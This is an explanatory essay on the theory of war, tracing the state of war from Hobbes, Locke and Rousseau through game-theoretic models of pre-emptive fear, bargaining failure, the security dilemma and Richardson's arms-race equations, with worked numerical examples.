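The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's archived entry *War* defines war as "actual, intentional and widespread armed conflict between political communities", which excludes threats, mutual disdain and gang fights. This is much closer to ordinary speech than Hobbes's definition, under which France and Germany were arguably at war in 1913, when they were arming against each other, as well as in 1916. Hobbes would need another word for the fighting that began in August 1914. His definition is also convenient for aggressors, because a government that says it is already at war can present its first attack as a continuation.

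Two armed states can still be at peace under Hobbes's definition. Norway and Sweden both have armies, but neither expects the other to invade, so they have the assurance that the definition requires for peace. Hobbes thought that kings are always in a posture of war, though one that spares their subjects the misery of the state of nature. But this is a further claim about where assurance can come from, and a reader can reject it and still accept the definition.

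If war meant only fighting, we would have no word for how relations between North and South Korea differ from those between Norway and Sweden. On most days nobody is shooting across either border. But although an armistice stopped the Korean War in 1953, no peace treaty followed, and hardly anyone farms the strip of land, about four kilometres wide, that separates the two Koreas. It is probably best to follow Rousseau and call the condition a state of war and the violence something else. Even then, "state of war" sounds all-or-nothing, while the danger to a farmer's harvest can range from slight to overwhelming.

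### What would end the state of war

Hobbes did not think victory could end the state of war. In *De Cive*, he argued that because the fighters are equals, the winner remains in so much danger that it would be a miracle if he lived to old age. He thought only assurance could end the war, and only a common power could provide that assurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his account, people's duty to obey a government ends when it can no longer protect them. They are therefore back in a state of war, even if its ministers still issue orders.

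For Locke, when a war ends depends on whether there is a judge. If both sides can go to law, the war ends when the force ends, so a traveller may kill a robber during the robbery but must take him to court afterwards. Without a judge, the war goes on until the aggressor offers peace, repairs the damage and makes the innocent party secure for the future. That last condition is close to what Hobbes meant by assurance, except that Locke expected the aggressor to be able to provide it himself.

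Rousseau thought a particular war could outlast the fighting. Nikolakakis reads him as requiring the victor to offer the defeated people a new social contract, without which the war has not truly been won. Ending the general state of war among states would take a federation. The translator C. E. Vaughan describes the plan, which Rousseau adapted from the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, in the introduction to *Rousseau on War* (1917). A common court would judge every dispute between the members, and a common army would enforce its decisions. Rousseau believed this would benefit every state in Europe but that shortsighted kings would never agree to it. Vaughan, writing during the First World War, added that the soldiers of such an army might have to fight their own countrymen, and he thought there was no chance they would.

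## How small fears multiply between two parties who can strike first

When neighbours stand ready to fight, their fear may grow out of proportion to the original threat and put them in more danger. Once B knows that A is afraid, B has a new reason to expect an attack, and A can work this out too. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, asks whether a small danger can grow in this way. Schelling wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked on defence, and later made it a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

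### The householder and the burglar

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot. The householder may shoot first because he expects the burglar to think this, and so on. Whoever fired could truthfully claim self-defence.

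Schelling saw the same problem among business partners who could each run off with the firm's money, and in a gang under pressure from the police. The gang has a reason to kill any member who might talk, which gives that member a reason to talk.

Fear of this kind depends on a first-strike advantage, which is how much better a side does by striking first than by being struck first. Deadly weapons alone do not create this advantage. Schelling pointed out that in a Western gunfight, where either man can kill the other, neither would gain by drawing first if both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim.

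People sometimes shoot simply because they are frightened. Schelling wanted to know whether two people who calculated correctly and understood their predicament could still reason their way from a small danger to a large one.

### Why "he thinks that I think" is not enough

His first idea was to combine the suspicions. Take the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, then the chance that he believes the householder really wants to, then the chance that he believes the householder believes this of him, and so on. Call these chances *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on. If any one of these things would make the burglar shoot, the total chance that he shoots is

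1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

If every chance in the series is 5%, the total is about 14% after three steps and about 40% after ten. Schelling rejected this apparent compounding because nothing in the situation determines the later numbers. Each is a separate guess, so the householder can raise the total by thinking of more steps.

Schelling then tried a version of the assurance game. Each side gets 1 if both wait and 0 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. He added a chance *P* that a side will attack without good reason, because it is mad, makes a mistake or secretly likes conquest. Both sides know this chance.

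Suppose B intends to wait. By waiting too, A gets on average

(1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* = 1 − 1.5*P*,

and by striking A gets 0.5(1 − *P*). Waiting is better as long as *P* is below one half. At 20%, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so A waits. B faces the same numbers and also waits. A might worry that B will strike out of fear of A, but A can see that a 20% danger is too small to make B strike. The second worry therefore adds nothing to the first, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. At 80%, waiting is worth −0.2 and striking 0.1, so both strike.

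In this game the danger either stays as it was or becomes a certainty. Schelling got the same result when he let the two sides take turns instead of choosing at the same moment. One dangerous party is enough to start the war. If B has a 60% chance of attacking senselessly and A only 20%, A strikes in self-defence, and B, expecting this, strikes too.

The larger the advantage of striking first, the less risk of attack each side can tolerate. If a surprise attack brings *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, each side waits only while *P*, the probability that the other will attack, is below 1 − *h*. When *h* is 0.5 the limit is 50%, but when *h* is 0.9 it is 10%.

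A side can therefore gain by giving up its power to surprise. In the case where B has a 60% chance of attacking senselessly, A expects 0.1 from waiting and 0.2 from striking, so A strikes, B does the same, and both get 0. If A's forces were too slow to surprise B, A would gain nothing by striking and would wait. B would then have no need to forestall A, and A could expect about 0.1 instead of 0. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's safe. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

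The American political scientist Robert Powell also doubted that a first-strike advantage is enough to make a crisis unstable. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), he studied games that stay completely stable despite such an advantage and identified four general conditions that ensure this stability.

### Nerves, committees and false alarms

Schelling did find that fears compound when he supposed that people shoot from nervousness. Suppose a householder and a burglar each have a chance of shooting equal to 5% plus half of the other's chance. The first 5% on each side adds 2.5 percentage points to the other, which then adds another 1.25, and so on until both reach 10%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both reach 50%.

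But this describes people whose nerves make them more likely to shoot. A rational person who looks at a burglar again decides either to shoot or to wait, rather than choosing to become somewhat more likely to shoot.

Schelling found two ways rational decisions could produce the same effect. In one, a committee votes on whether to attack. Its members disagree about how much danger would justify an attack, so more of them vote for it as the danger grows, and the result may depend on who is absent that day. The committee's chance of attacking therefore rises gradually with the danger, even though each member votes only yes or no.

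The other is a government with an imperfect warning system. Its officers may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an aircraft and launch an attack. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors, but with any given system, officers who demand less evidence before launching will miss fewer real attacks and respond to more false alarms. If the government thinks an attack has become more likely, it may sensibly tell its officers to demand less evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other government good reason to demand less evidence too.

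Here, fear compounds even though both parties calculate correctly and do not want war. The danger may settle at a higher level or keep growing, depending on how strongly each responds to the other. Both would be safer if both demanded more evidence of an attack before striking, but neither gains by doing so alone. Schelling calculated that if the two are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical warning systems, they would do best to have none.

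They would find it hard to check that the other side was keeping such an agreement, because an inspector can see a radar dish but not how long a commander would wait to confirm an attack. Schelling thought a rich country might therefore prefer to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system. The rich country would benefit because it is the one the rival would attack on a false alarm.

The model applies only when governments must act quickly on a warning or suffer badly for the delay. A government whose weapons could survive a first strike could wait to find out whether its officers had mistaken seagulls for an attack.

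### When neither side knows how reluctant the other is

In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed that fear can also compound without false alarms. A Hobbesian trap is a conflict that breaks out because each side fears the other will strike first, though both would prefer peace. Baliga and Sjöström assume that each side knows how reluctant it is to attack but not how reluctant the other is.

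Striking costs the attacker *c*, which may include money, soldiers' lives and a bad conscience. An attacker who catches a passive opponent gains *m*, and the opponent loses *d*. A's payoffs are then:

| A's payoff | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −*d* |
| A strikes | *m* − *c* | −*c* |

Let *p* be the chance that B strikes. On average, waiting is worth −*dp* to A, and striking is worth *m*(1 − *p*) − *c*. Striking is better when

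*c* < *m* + (*d* − *m*)*p*.

Baliga and Sjöström treat *m* as a measure of greed and *d* as a measure of fear. They assume that *d* is larger than *m*, so A becomes more willing to strike as B becomes more likely to strike.

Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, *m* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.9. The 5% of people with costs below 0.05 will strike no matter what they expect the other side to do. The 10% with costs above 0.9 would rather suffer an attack than make one. Those in between are security seekers, who would not attack if they felt safe but would strike an opponent they expected to strike them.

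Everybody can work out that at least 5% of people will strike. With *p* at 0.05, a person strikes if his cost is below 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, which is 0.0925. So at least 9.25% will strike. Everybody can work that out too, and the greater danger raises the limit to about 0.129, then to 0.159, then to 0.185. Each round adds less than the last. The process ends when the share of people who strike, *s*, creates just enough danger to keep the same people striking:

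*s* = 0.05 + 0.85*s*, so *s* = 0.05/0.15 = 1/3.

A third of people strike, although only 5% would attack an opponent who was sure to stay passive. Security seekers make up 85% of the attackers. Two strangers would keep the peace about 90% of the time if only that 5% attacked, but with a third of people attacking, they keep it about 44% of the time.

The result is very sensitive to *d*, the loss that a victim suffers:

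| Loss to the victim, *d* | Share who would strike a passive opponent | Share who strike in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 83% |
| 1.05 | 5% | 100% |

At *d* = 1.05, nobody would rather suffer an attack than make one, and the limit for striking becomes 0.05 + *p*. Each round of reasoning now adds five percentage points, so the share who strike rises from 5% to 10% to 15% and reaches 100% in the twentieth round. Everyone, including the eager attackers, would have done better if all had waited.

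Unlike the assurance game, this model has no peaceful equilibrium when *d* is 1.05, and the number of eager attackers hardly matters. Even if *m* were 0.001, so that only one person in a thousand wanted to attack a passive opponent, everyone would strike. Baliga and Sjöström reached a similar result in an earlier model about buying weapons, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2001). In that model, an arms race is certain if each state sees even a tiny chance that the other will arm no matter what.

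But with so few eager attackers, the reasoning takes about eighty rounds, and few people would follow it that far. In the first example, with *d* at 0.9, people who stopped after three rounds would expect only about 13% to strike.

The chain also continues only if each rise in danger leads more people to attack. Suppose *d* is again 0.9 and 5% of people are eager attackers, but everyone else has a cost of at least 0.1. A 5% danger of attack leads only people with costs below 0.0925 to strike first, and nobody besides the eager attackers has a cost that low. The share of attackers therefore stays at 5% instead of rising to a third, even though a victim loses as much as before.

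This explains why small fears did not compound in Schelling's game with known payoffs. A small danger there either led a whole side to strike or had no effect. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, people have every degree of reluctance to strike, so a small danger always leads someone to do it, and nobody can see how reluctant his opponent is. Baliga and Sjöström quote a similar point from Hobbes's *De Cive*, that the wicked may be fewer than the righteous, but "because we cannot distinguish them" even honest people must be on their guard.

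### What a costlier war deters

A later version of the model, in *Causes of War* (2024), explicitly includes the first-strike advantage. Two equally strong sides each have a 50% chance of winning if both strike. If only one strikes, its chance rises to, say, 70%. In a war, each side suffers losses equal to 15% of the disputed land's value, and a side that strikes also incurs a private cost.

If B is going to wait, A gains 0.2 from better odds by striking but loses 0.15 in the war that follows, so A would strike only if its private cost were below 0.05. If B is going to strike, war will come whatever A does, and A loses the 0.15 either way. Striking still gains A 0.2, because it raises A's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, so A would strike if its private cost were below 0.2. Raising the losses from war therefore discourages people who would attack for gain, but it has no direct effect on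 those who already expect an attack. It can reassure them only by reducing the number of eager attackers.

Fear does not always make people more aggressive, though. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström studied disputes in which one side seizes territory and the other may give way instead of fighting. If war would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, each side grabs land because it fears the other will. If war would do great harm, their model resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A side then grabs land when it expects its opponent to be too frightened to resist, and holds back when its opponent is more threatening.

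Making war more destructive can even make conflict more likely in such a dispute, because it encourages each side to think that the other will give way. But where a surprise attack leads straight to war, its target has no chance to give way first, and fear can still drive both sides to strike even if the war will be very destructive.

### Why more weapons can deter or destabilise

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel use a similar distinction between greed and fear in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008) to study what happens when both sides acquire more weapons. In their model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to keep the peace, and the first attack starts a war. Let *V* be the value of lasting peace to a group, *F* the value of striking first, *W* the value of a war in which both strike at the same time, and *S* the value of a war in which the other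 side strikes first, where *F* > *W* > *S*.

A group loses *V* − *F* if it attacks a peaceful neighbour, and gains *W* − *S* if it strikes at the same time as an attacking neighbour instead of waiting. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever *V* is at least *F*. The gap between *W* and *S* doesn't matter then, because each group can count on the other to wait.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel then let each group estimate the value of peace separately, with a small error. Suppose one group's estimate falls exactly where it would switch from keeping the peace to attacking. The other group's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so the first group should put the chance of an attack at roughly one half. Waiting is then worth the average of *V* and *S*, and striking the average of *F* and *W*. So peace survives only if

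*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*.

This condition applies even if the errors are tiny. Here is how it works with some invented numbers:

| | Few weapons | More guns on both sides | Weapons that ruin both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace, *V* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Striking first, *F* | 7 | 6 | −20 |
| Both striking, *W* | 4 | 3 | −21 |
| Waiting while the other strikes, *S* | 2 | −2 | −22 |
| Loss from attacking a peaceful neighbour, *V* − *F* | 3 | 4 | 30 |
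| Gain from striking an attacker, *W* − *S* | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Does peace survive? | Yes | No | Yes |

The extra guns make peace fail, even though attacking a peaceful neighbour now leaves the attacker worse off by 4 instead of 3. The guns do most harm to a group that waits while the other strikes, so the gain from striking an attacker rises from 2 to 5. In the last column the weapons are so destructive that it hardly matters who fires first, and peace is safer than it was with few weapons.

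Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. These cases prompted the model but did not test it, and civil wars differ from the Cold War in many other ways. The argument about nuclear weapons also holds only if a country suffers almost as much from striking first as from striking second. If one side could destroy the other's missiles before launch, the gap between *W* and *S* could be very large.

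In this model, unequal strength can be safer than equal strength. If A is far stronger than B, A will win even if B strikes first, so neither has much reason to forestall the other. But B must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable, or A will attack out of greed.

A promise to send outside peacekeepers can also make war either more or less likely. Peacekeepers who arrive only after a delay shorten the war and so reduce what an attacker has to lose. A model without uncertainty therefore predicts that the promise makes war more likely. But peacekeepers also rescue the victim, so a group that expects them has less to fear from waiting. This second effect is larger when the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse, as it might if the attacker kept taking towns.

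### Why the two sides do not bargain instead

War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of the disputed land should leave both better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why the two sides don't agree on one. One of his answers is that a large first-strike advantage can make every such agreement impossible to keep.

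Let the land be worth 1, and let *x* be A's share under an agreement. A wins with chance *p*f if it strikes first and with chance *p*s if B does, and the winner takes everything. War costs A *c*A and B *c*B. By attacking first, A can expect *p*f − *c*A, so it will keep the agreement only if

*x* ≥ *p*f − *c*A.

If B attacks first, B wins with chance 1 − *p*s and can expect 1 − *p*s − *c*B. B's share under the agreement is 1 − *x*, so B will keep it only if 1 − *x* is at least that much, which means

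*x* ≤ *p*s + *c*B.

No share satisfies both conditions if the smallest that A will accept is more than the largest that B will allow. This happens when

*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B.

In words, no agreement will hold if the first-strike advantage is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose whoever strikes first has a 0.7 chance of winning, the other side has a 0.3 chance, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A can get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by attacking, so it will accept no less. B is in the same position, so their demands total 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. The first-strike advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, twice the combined losses of 0.2.

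Both would still prefer an even split to a war that they began together. The trouble is that neither would keep to it, as their payoffs show:

| Even split of the land | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| A strikes | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone would not help. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell (2006) traces pre-emptive and preventive wars to the same problem: a large, rapid shift in power can make promises worthless.

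If each side's costs rise to 0.25, striking a passive opponent brings 0.45, less than the 0.5 from peace. Striking an attacker brings 0.25, while waiting brings 0.05. The game is now an assurance game, in which the only reason to attack is fear that the other side will. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two governments would fail to settle such a case, since they could simply talk, and he cited Powell's objection to Schelling in support.

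His argument is convincing if each government knows that the other prefers peace. It is less convincing in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a government cannot tell whether it faces a security seeker or an eager attacker, and both would claim to want peace. This does not settle whether talk can ever overcome the problem.

Some advantages of attacking still leave room for agreement. Fearon found that if the attacker's only advantage is smaller losses than the defender's, the range of workable agreements narrows but never disappears. If new weapons make stalemate less likely and both total victory and total defeat more likely, a government that cares most about survival may become more willing to settle.

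A common power that enforced the even split would remove Fearon's difficulty, as Hobbes would have expected. But Baliga and Sjöström show in *Causes of War* that enforcement may not be enough. In their model, fear makes war certain without enforcement. Both sides sign if a mediator offers an enforceable treaty with an equal split, but they may not reach agreement if one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer instead.

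Suppose that if B refuses A's offer, they fight a war that each has an even chance of winning. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, plus a private loss of anything from 0 to 0.3. Even a B with no private loss expects only 0.4 from fighting, so A can be sure of peace by offering 0.4 and keeping 0.6. If A offers 0.35 instead, B refuses whenever its private loss is below 0.05, which is one time in six. An A with no private loss then gets 0.65 five times in six and expects 0.4 otherwise, or about 0.608 on average. Such an A will therefore run a one-in-six risk of war to gain less than a hundredth of the land.

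Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every agreement. European leaders in 1914 saw a very great advantage in striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

With costs of 0.1 each and no first-strike advantage, the two sides would keep to any agreement that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the land. If the first striker wins with chance 0.55 and the victim with 0.45, that range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose the only border that either side can defend is a river that leaves A with 0.42. A would accept that border if striking first gave no advantage, but with the advantage A would do better to attack.

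## How arming for defence frightens the other side

Neighbours can frighten each other long before either thinks of striking first. Suppose A hears of robberies in the next valley and buys a rifle. B hasn't heard about the robberies. He sees only that A could now shoot him from across the field, so he buys a rifle too. Neither plans to attack, and there may be no advantage in shooting first. But both have paid for rifles, and each now has a more dangerous neighbour.

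Schelling's householder has seconds to decide whether to shoot, whereas the fear between A and B can grow for years through purchases that each regards as sensible precautions. Writers on international politics usually use the term "security dilemma" for this slower process.

### Herz's vicious circle and Butterfield's counter-fear

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that where groups live side by side with no higher authority, each must worry that others will attack, dominate or destroy it. Each group acquires more power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". No group ever feels entirely safe, so the competition continues. Herz thought that societies had faced this problem throughout history, and that the atomic bomb had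 only made it extreme.

Hobbes had come close to this in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where he said that a man cannot be sure of keeping the power he has unless he acquires more. Herz added that the extra power alarms other people, who then acquire more themselves, leaving the first man no safer than before. Herz's argument also needs fewer assumptions than Hobbes's. It does not require anyone to enjoy conquest, care about glory or invade, since unused weapons are enough to cause alarm.

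The English historian Herbert Butterfield developed a similar idea at about the same time, in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He observed that people feel their own fear vividly but find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. They know they mean no harm and forget that others cannot see into their minds. Booth and Wheeler note in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008) that Butterfield called this inability to enter into another's "counter-fear" the irreducible dilemma.

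Hobbes's people understand one another better than Butterfield's do, because each knows that his neighbours distrust him, just as he distrusts them. If A understood that B had bought a rifle out of fear, A might try to calm B. But if A thinks he is obviously harmless, he will look for a reason other than fear, and will probably conclude that B means to use the rifle.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gives an example from 1949 in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the treaty founding NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On this reasoning, a Soviet complaint about the treaty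 could only be evidence of guilt.

According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion, which he called Hobbesian fear, while Herz thought that adversaries could come to recognise each other's fear. Some evidence supports Herz's view. Jervis reports that by the 1970s most American decision-makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and 36% of military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand.

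### Why the dilemma is worse at some times than at others

A person who bars his windows becomes safer without alarming anyone except burglars. Governments seldom have such harmless precautions. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey told the king that this navy could not threaten Germany as a German navy would threaten Britain, because no victory at sea would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. But a navy that could protect British trade could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended.

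If every precaution had this effect, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" He answers that the dilemma varies in strength. Some states can safely wait and see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, took a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and feared that revolutions would spread, so its chief minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states. Austria's efforts to protect itself therefore threatened other states in a way that Britain's did not.

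Jervis then focuses on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The other is whether weapons and policies that protect a state can be told apart from those that threaten its neighbours.

The offence-defence balance affects both the cost of keeping up with a rival and the value of striking first. Suppose A spends an extra 100 on its army, and each side can restore its safety by spending half as much as the other's latest increase. B spends 50 on defences, A responds with 25, and the increases soon become trivial. A ends up spending about 133 more than before, and B about 67. If each side has to spend 90 to offset 100, A's extra spending comes to about 526 and B's to about 474. If each has to spend more than 100, the race has no natural end.

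Geography often helps the defender, because oceans, mountains, large rivers and a lack of roads slow an attacker down. The British politician Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan for having few roads and no railways, which kept the Russian army away from India. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours used. This made invasion harder in both directions, because neither side's trains could run on the other's tracks.

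Governments can also change the balance by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Japan could still have captured the Philippines but would have struggled to go further, and an American fleet attacking Japan would have had no strong base nearby. A Japanese diplomat described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." Japan abandoned the arrangement in the 1930s.

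### Telling a shield from a sword

If defensive weapons are useless for attack, a state can protect itself without endangering anyone. Jervis's clearest example is a line of forts with fixed guns, which can stop an army but can't occupy foreign land. When defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, states that only want security can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get some warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first acquire different weapons. And they can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking.

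Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought this was impossible, because whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or defensive, even if others were hard to classify. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

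Madariaga's objection is stronger when weapons are used in combination. In 1973 Egypt could attack Israel only because anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, covered its troops. Defences at home may also free a government to attack elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid. Booth and Wheeler describe a similar worry about American missile defences. George W. Bush's administration said these would protect the country from a limited attack by states such as Iran or North Korea, but Russian and Chinese planners feared that the United States might destroy most of their missiles in a surprise attack and use the defences to stop the rest.

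Their fear stems from the way nuclear weapons deter attack. If two states can each destroy the other's cities, neither dares to attack. A state that could protect its own cities would escape this restraint, so defending civilians can look like preparing for war. Missiles on submarines, by contrast, do little to threaten a rival who also keeps his missiles on submarines, because submarines are hard to find and so hard to attack. Jervis therefore regarded them as defensive, provided both governments wanted only a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate.

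Governments also judge a rival's intentions by how many arms it buys, sometimes wrongly. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan's spokesman said that the United States, by refusing to allow Japan 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 60%, seemed to want to keep open the possibility of attack. In January 1939, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more arms for. Chamberlain's suspicion was correct, but the United States was not planning to attack Japan.

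### Jervis's four situations

The two variables together give four situations:

| | Attack is easier than defence | Defence is easier than attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Severe dilemma. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Milder dilemma. Most periods of history |
| **Defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Two powers with missile submarines that are easy to find | Little danger. Europe before 1914, if its leaders had understood their weapons |

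In the worst situation, a state that wants only safety buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has the same reasons to use them early. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this. Bismarck's wars had been quick, with small losses, and most leaders expected the next one to be similar. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to one another's military budgets, and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely.

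For most of history, attacking has been harder than defending because attackers usually had to overcome walls and other obstacles. But a defender's army could also march out and attack. In these conditions, states can be fairly safe with forces no larger than their rivals', though they may still misjudge one another.

Jervis's only example of the situation at the bottom left is an imaginary nuclear one. Missile submarines are distinct from the forces that hunt them, so a government could show restraint by not building the hunters. But if hunting worked well, governments would be strongly tempted to do it. A government that knew it would never attack might hunt its rival's submarines for its own protection, and fail to see why the rival was alarmed.

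Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders were wrong about their weapons. Machine guns and trenches gave the defender an enormous advantage, as the war soon showed. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, Germany and France could both have made their borders almost impregnable, and nobody would have been in a hurry in the summer of 1914. This makes beliefs about weapons at least as important as the weapons themselves. But his argument is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the article that, for most of the period between 1871 and 1914, nobody could have told offensive forces in Europe from defensive ones. If that remark is right, better-informed leaders would have moved Europe only to the top right of the table, which is not the safest place in it.

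### When firmness works and when it backfires

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts grow. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness. Concessions encourage him to demand more, and war comes because his opponents were not firm enough. In the spiral model, both sides want only safety, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility. Threats then confirm the rival's fears, and war comes because both sides were too firm.

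A policy that suits one model does harm when the other applies. Many people in Britain concluded after 1918 that the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, which made the government of the 1930s readier to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Jervis writes that its policy was well designed for a frightened Germany but "helped destroy Europe". A government that learns only the lesson of the 1930s may make the opposite mistake and treat a frightened rival as another Hitler.

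The choice would be easy if governments knew which kind of rival they faced. Booth and Wheeler accordingly divide the security dilemma into a dilemma of interpretation, about what the rival intends, and a dilemma of response, about what to do. Some invented numbers show how the two are connected. Suppose A must either arm or try to reassure B, and stands to lose the following amounts:

| A's loss | B wants only safety | B is greedy |
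|---|---|---|
| A arms | 3 (the arms cost 1, the needless hostility 2) | 1 (the arms cost 1, and B is deterred) |
| A reassures B | 0 | 6 (B takes advantage) |

If *q* is the chance that B is greedy, A loses on average 3 − 2*q* by arming and 6*q* by trying reassurance. Arming is better only when *q* is above 37.5%. If A puts the chance at 30%, it should try reassurance.

Suppose that A has already bought a few weapons, and B responds by buying some too. A greedy B would do this 95% of the time, and a frightened B 90% of the time, so the response is very weak evidence of greed. A should raise its estimate of the chance that B is greedy only from 30% to 31%. But if A reasons as Acheson did, and thinks that a peaceful B would have only a 10% chance of arming against such a harmless neighbour, its estimate rises to 80% and it arms in earnest. A's arithmetic is correct, but A has failed to see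 that it looks threatening to B.

American policy faces this problem today. The political scientist Charles Glaser explains in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state. If China and Russia are greedy, the United States should strengthen its military advantages, show resolve and try to weaken them, but if they are insecure, the same policy may make them more dangerous. A rival can also be both greedy and insecure, which neither of Jervis's models describes.

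### Richardson's arms race

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the spiral into equations long before Herz named the dilemma. Let *x* be A's stock of arms and *y* be B's. In the simplest case, where the two sides are alike, the stocks change at these rates:

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

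Here *k* measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, *a* measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is a fixed grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Arms stop growing when both changes are zero. Since the two sides are alike, *x* and *y* are then equal, which gives

*x* = *y* = *g*/(*a* − *k*).

With *a* and *g* both equal to 1, each side settles at 2 when *k* is 0.5 and at 10 when *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, there is no limit. If both start with nothing and adjust once a year, their arms grow like this:

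| Strength of reaction, *k* | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.71 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | No limit |

For the first few years, a race that will end at 10 is hard to distinguish from one that will never end.

The formula has the same form as the one for the share of attackers in Baliga and Sjöström's model. In that model, people work out the whole chain of fear in advance, whereas Richardson's governments react to what they see. He described his equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think.

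One calm party can keep a race within bounds. Suppose *a* and *g* are still 1, but A adds 1.5 for every unit that B has, while B adds only 0.5 for every unit that A has. The arms settle at 10 for A and 6 for B, even though A overreacts. But if B's reaction rises to 0.7, the race has no limit. With *a* equal to 1 on both sides, the race settles only if the two reactions multiplied together come to less than 1.

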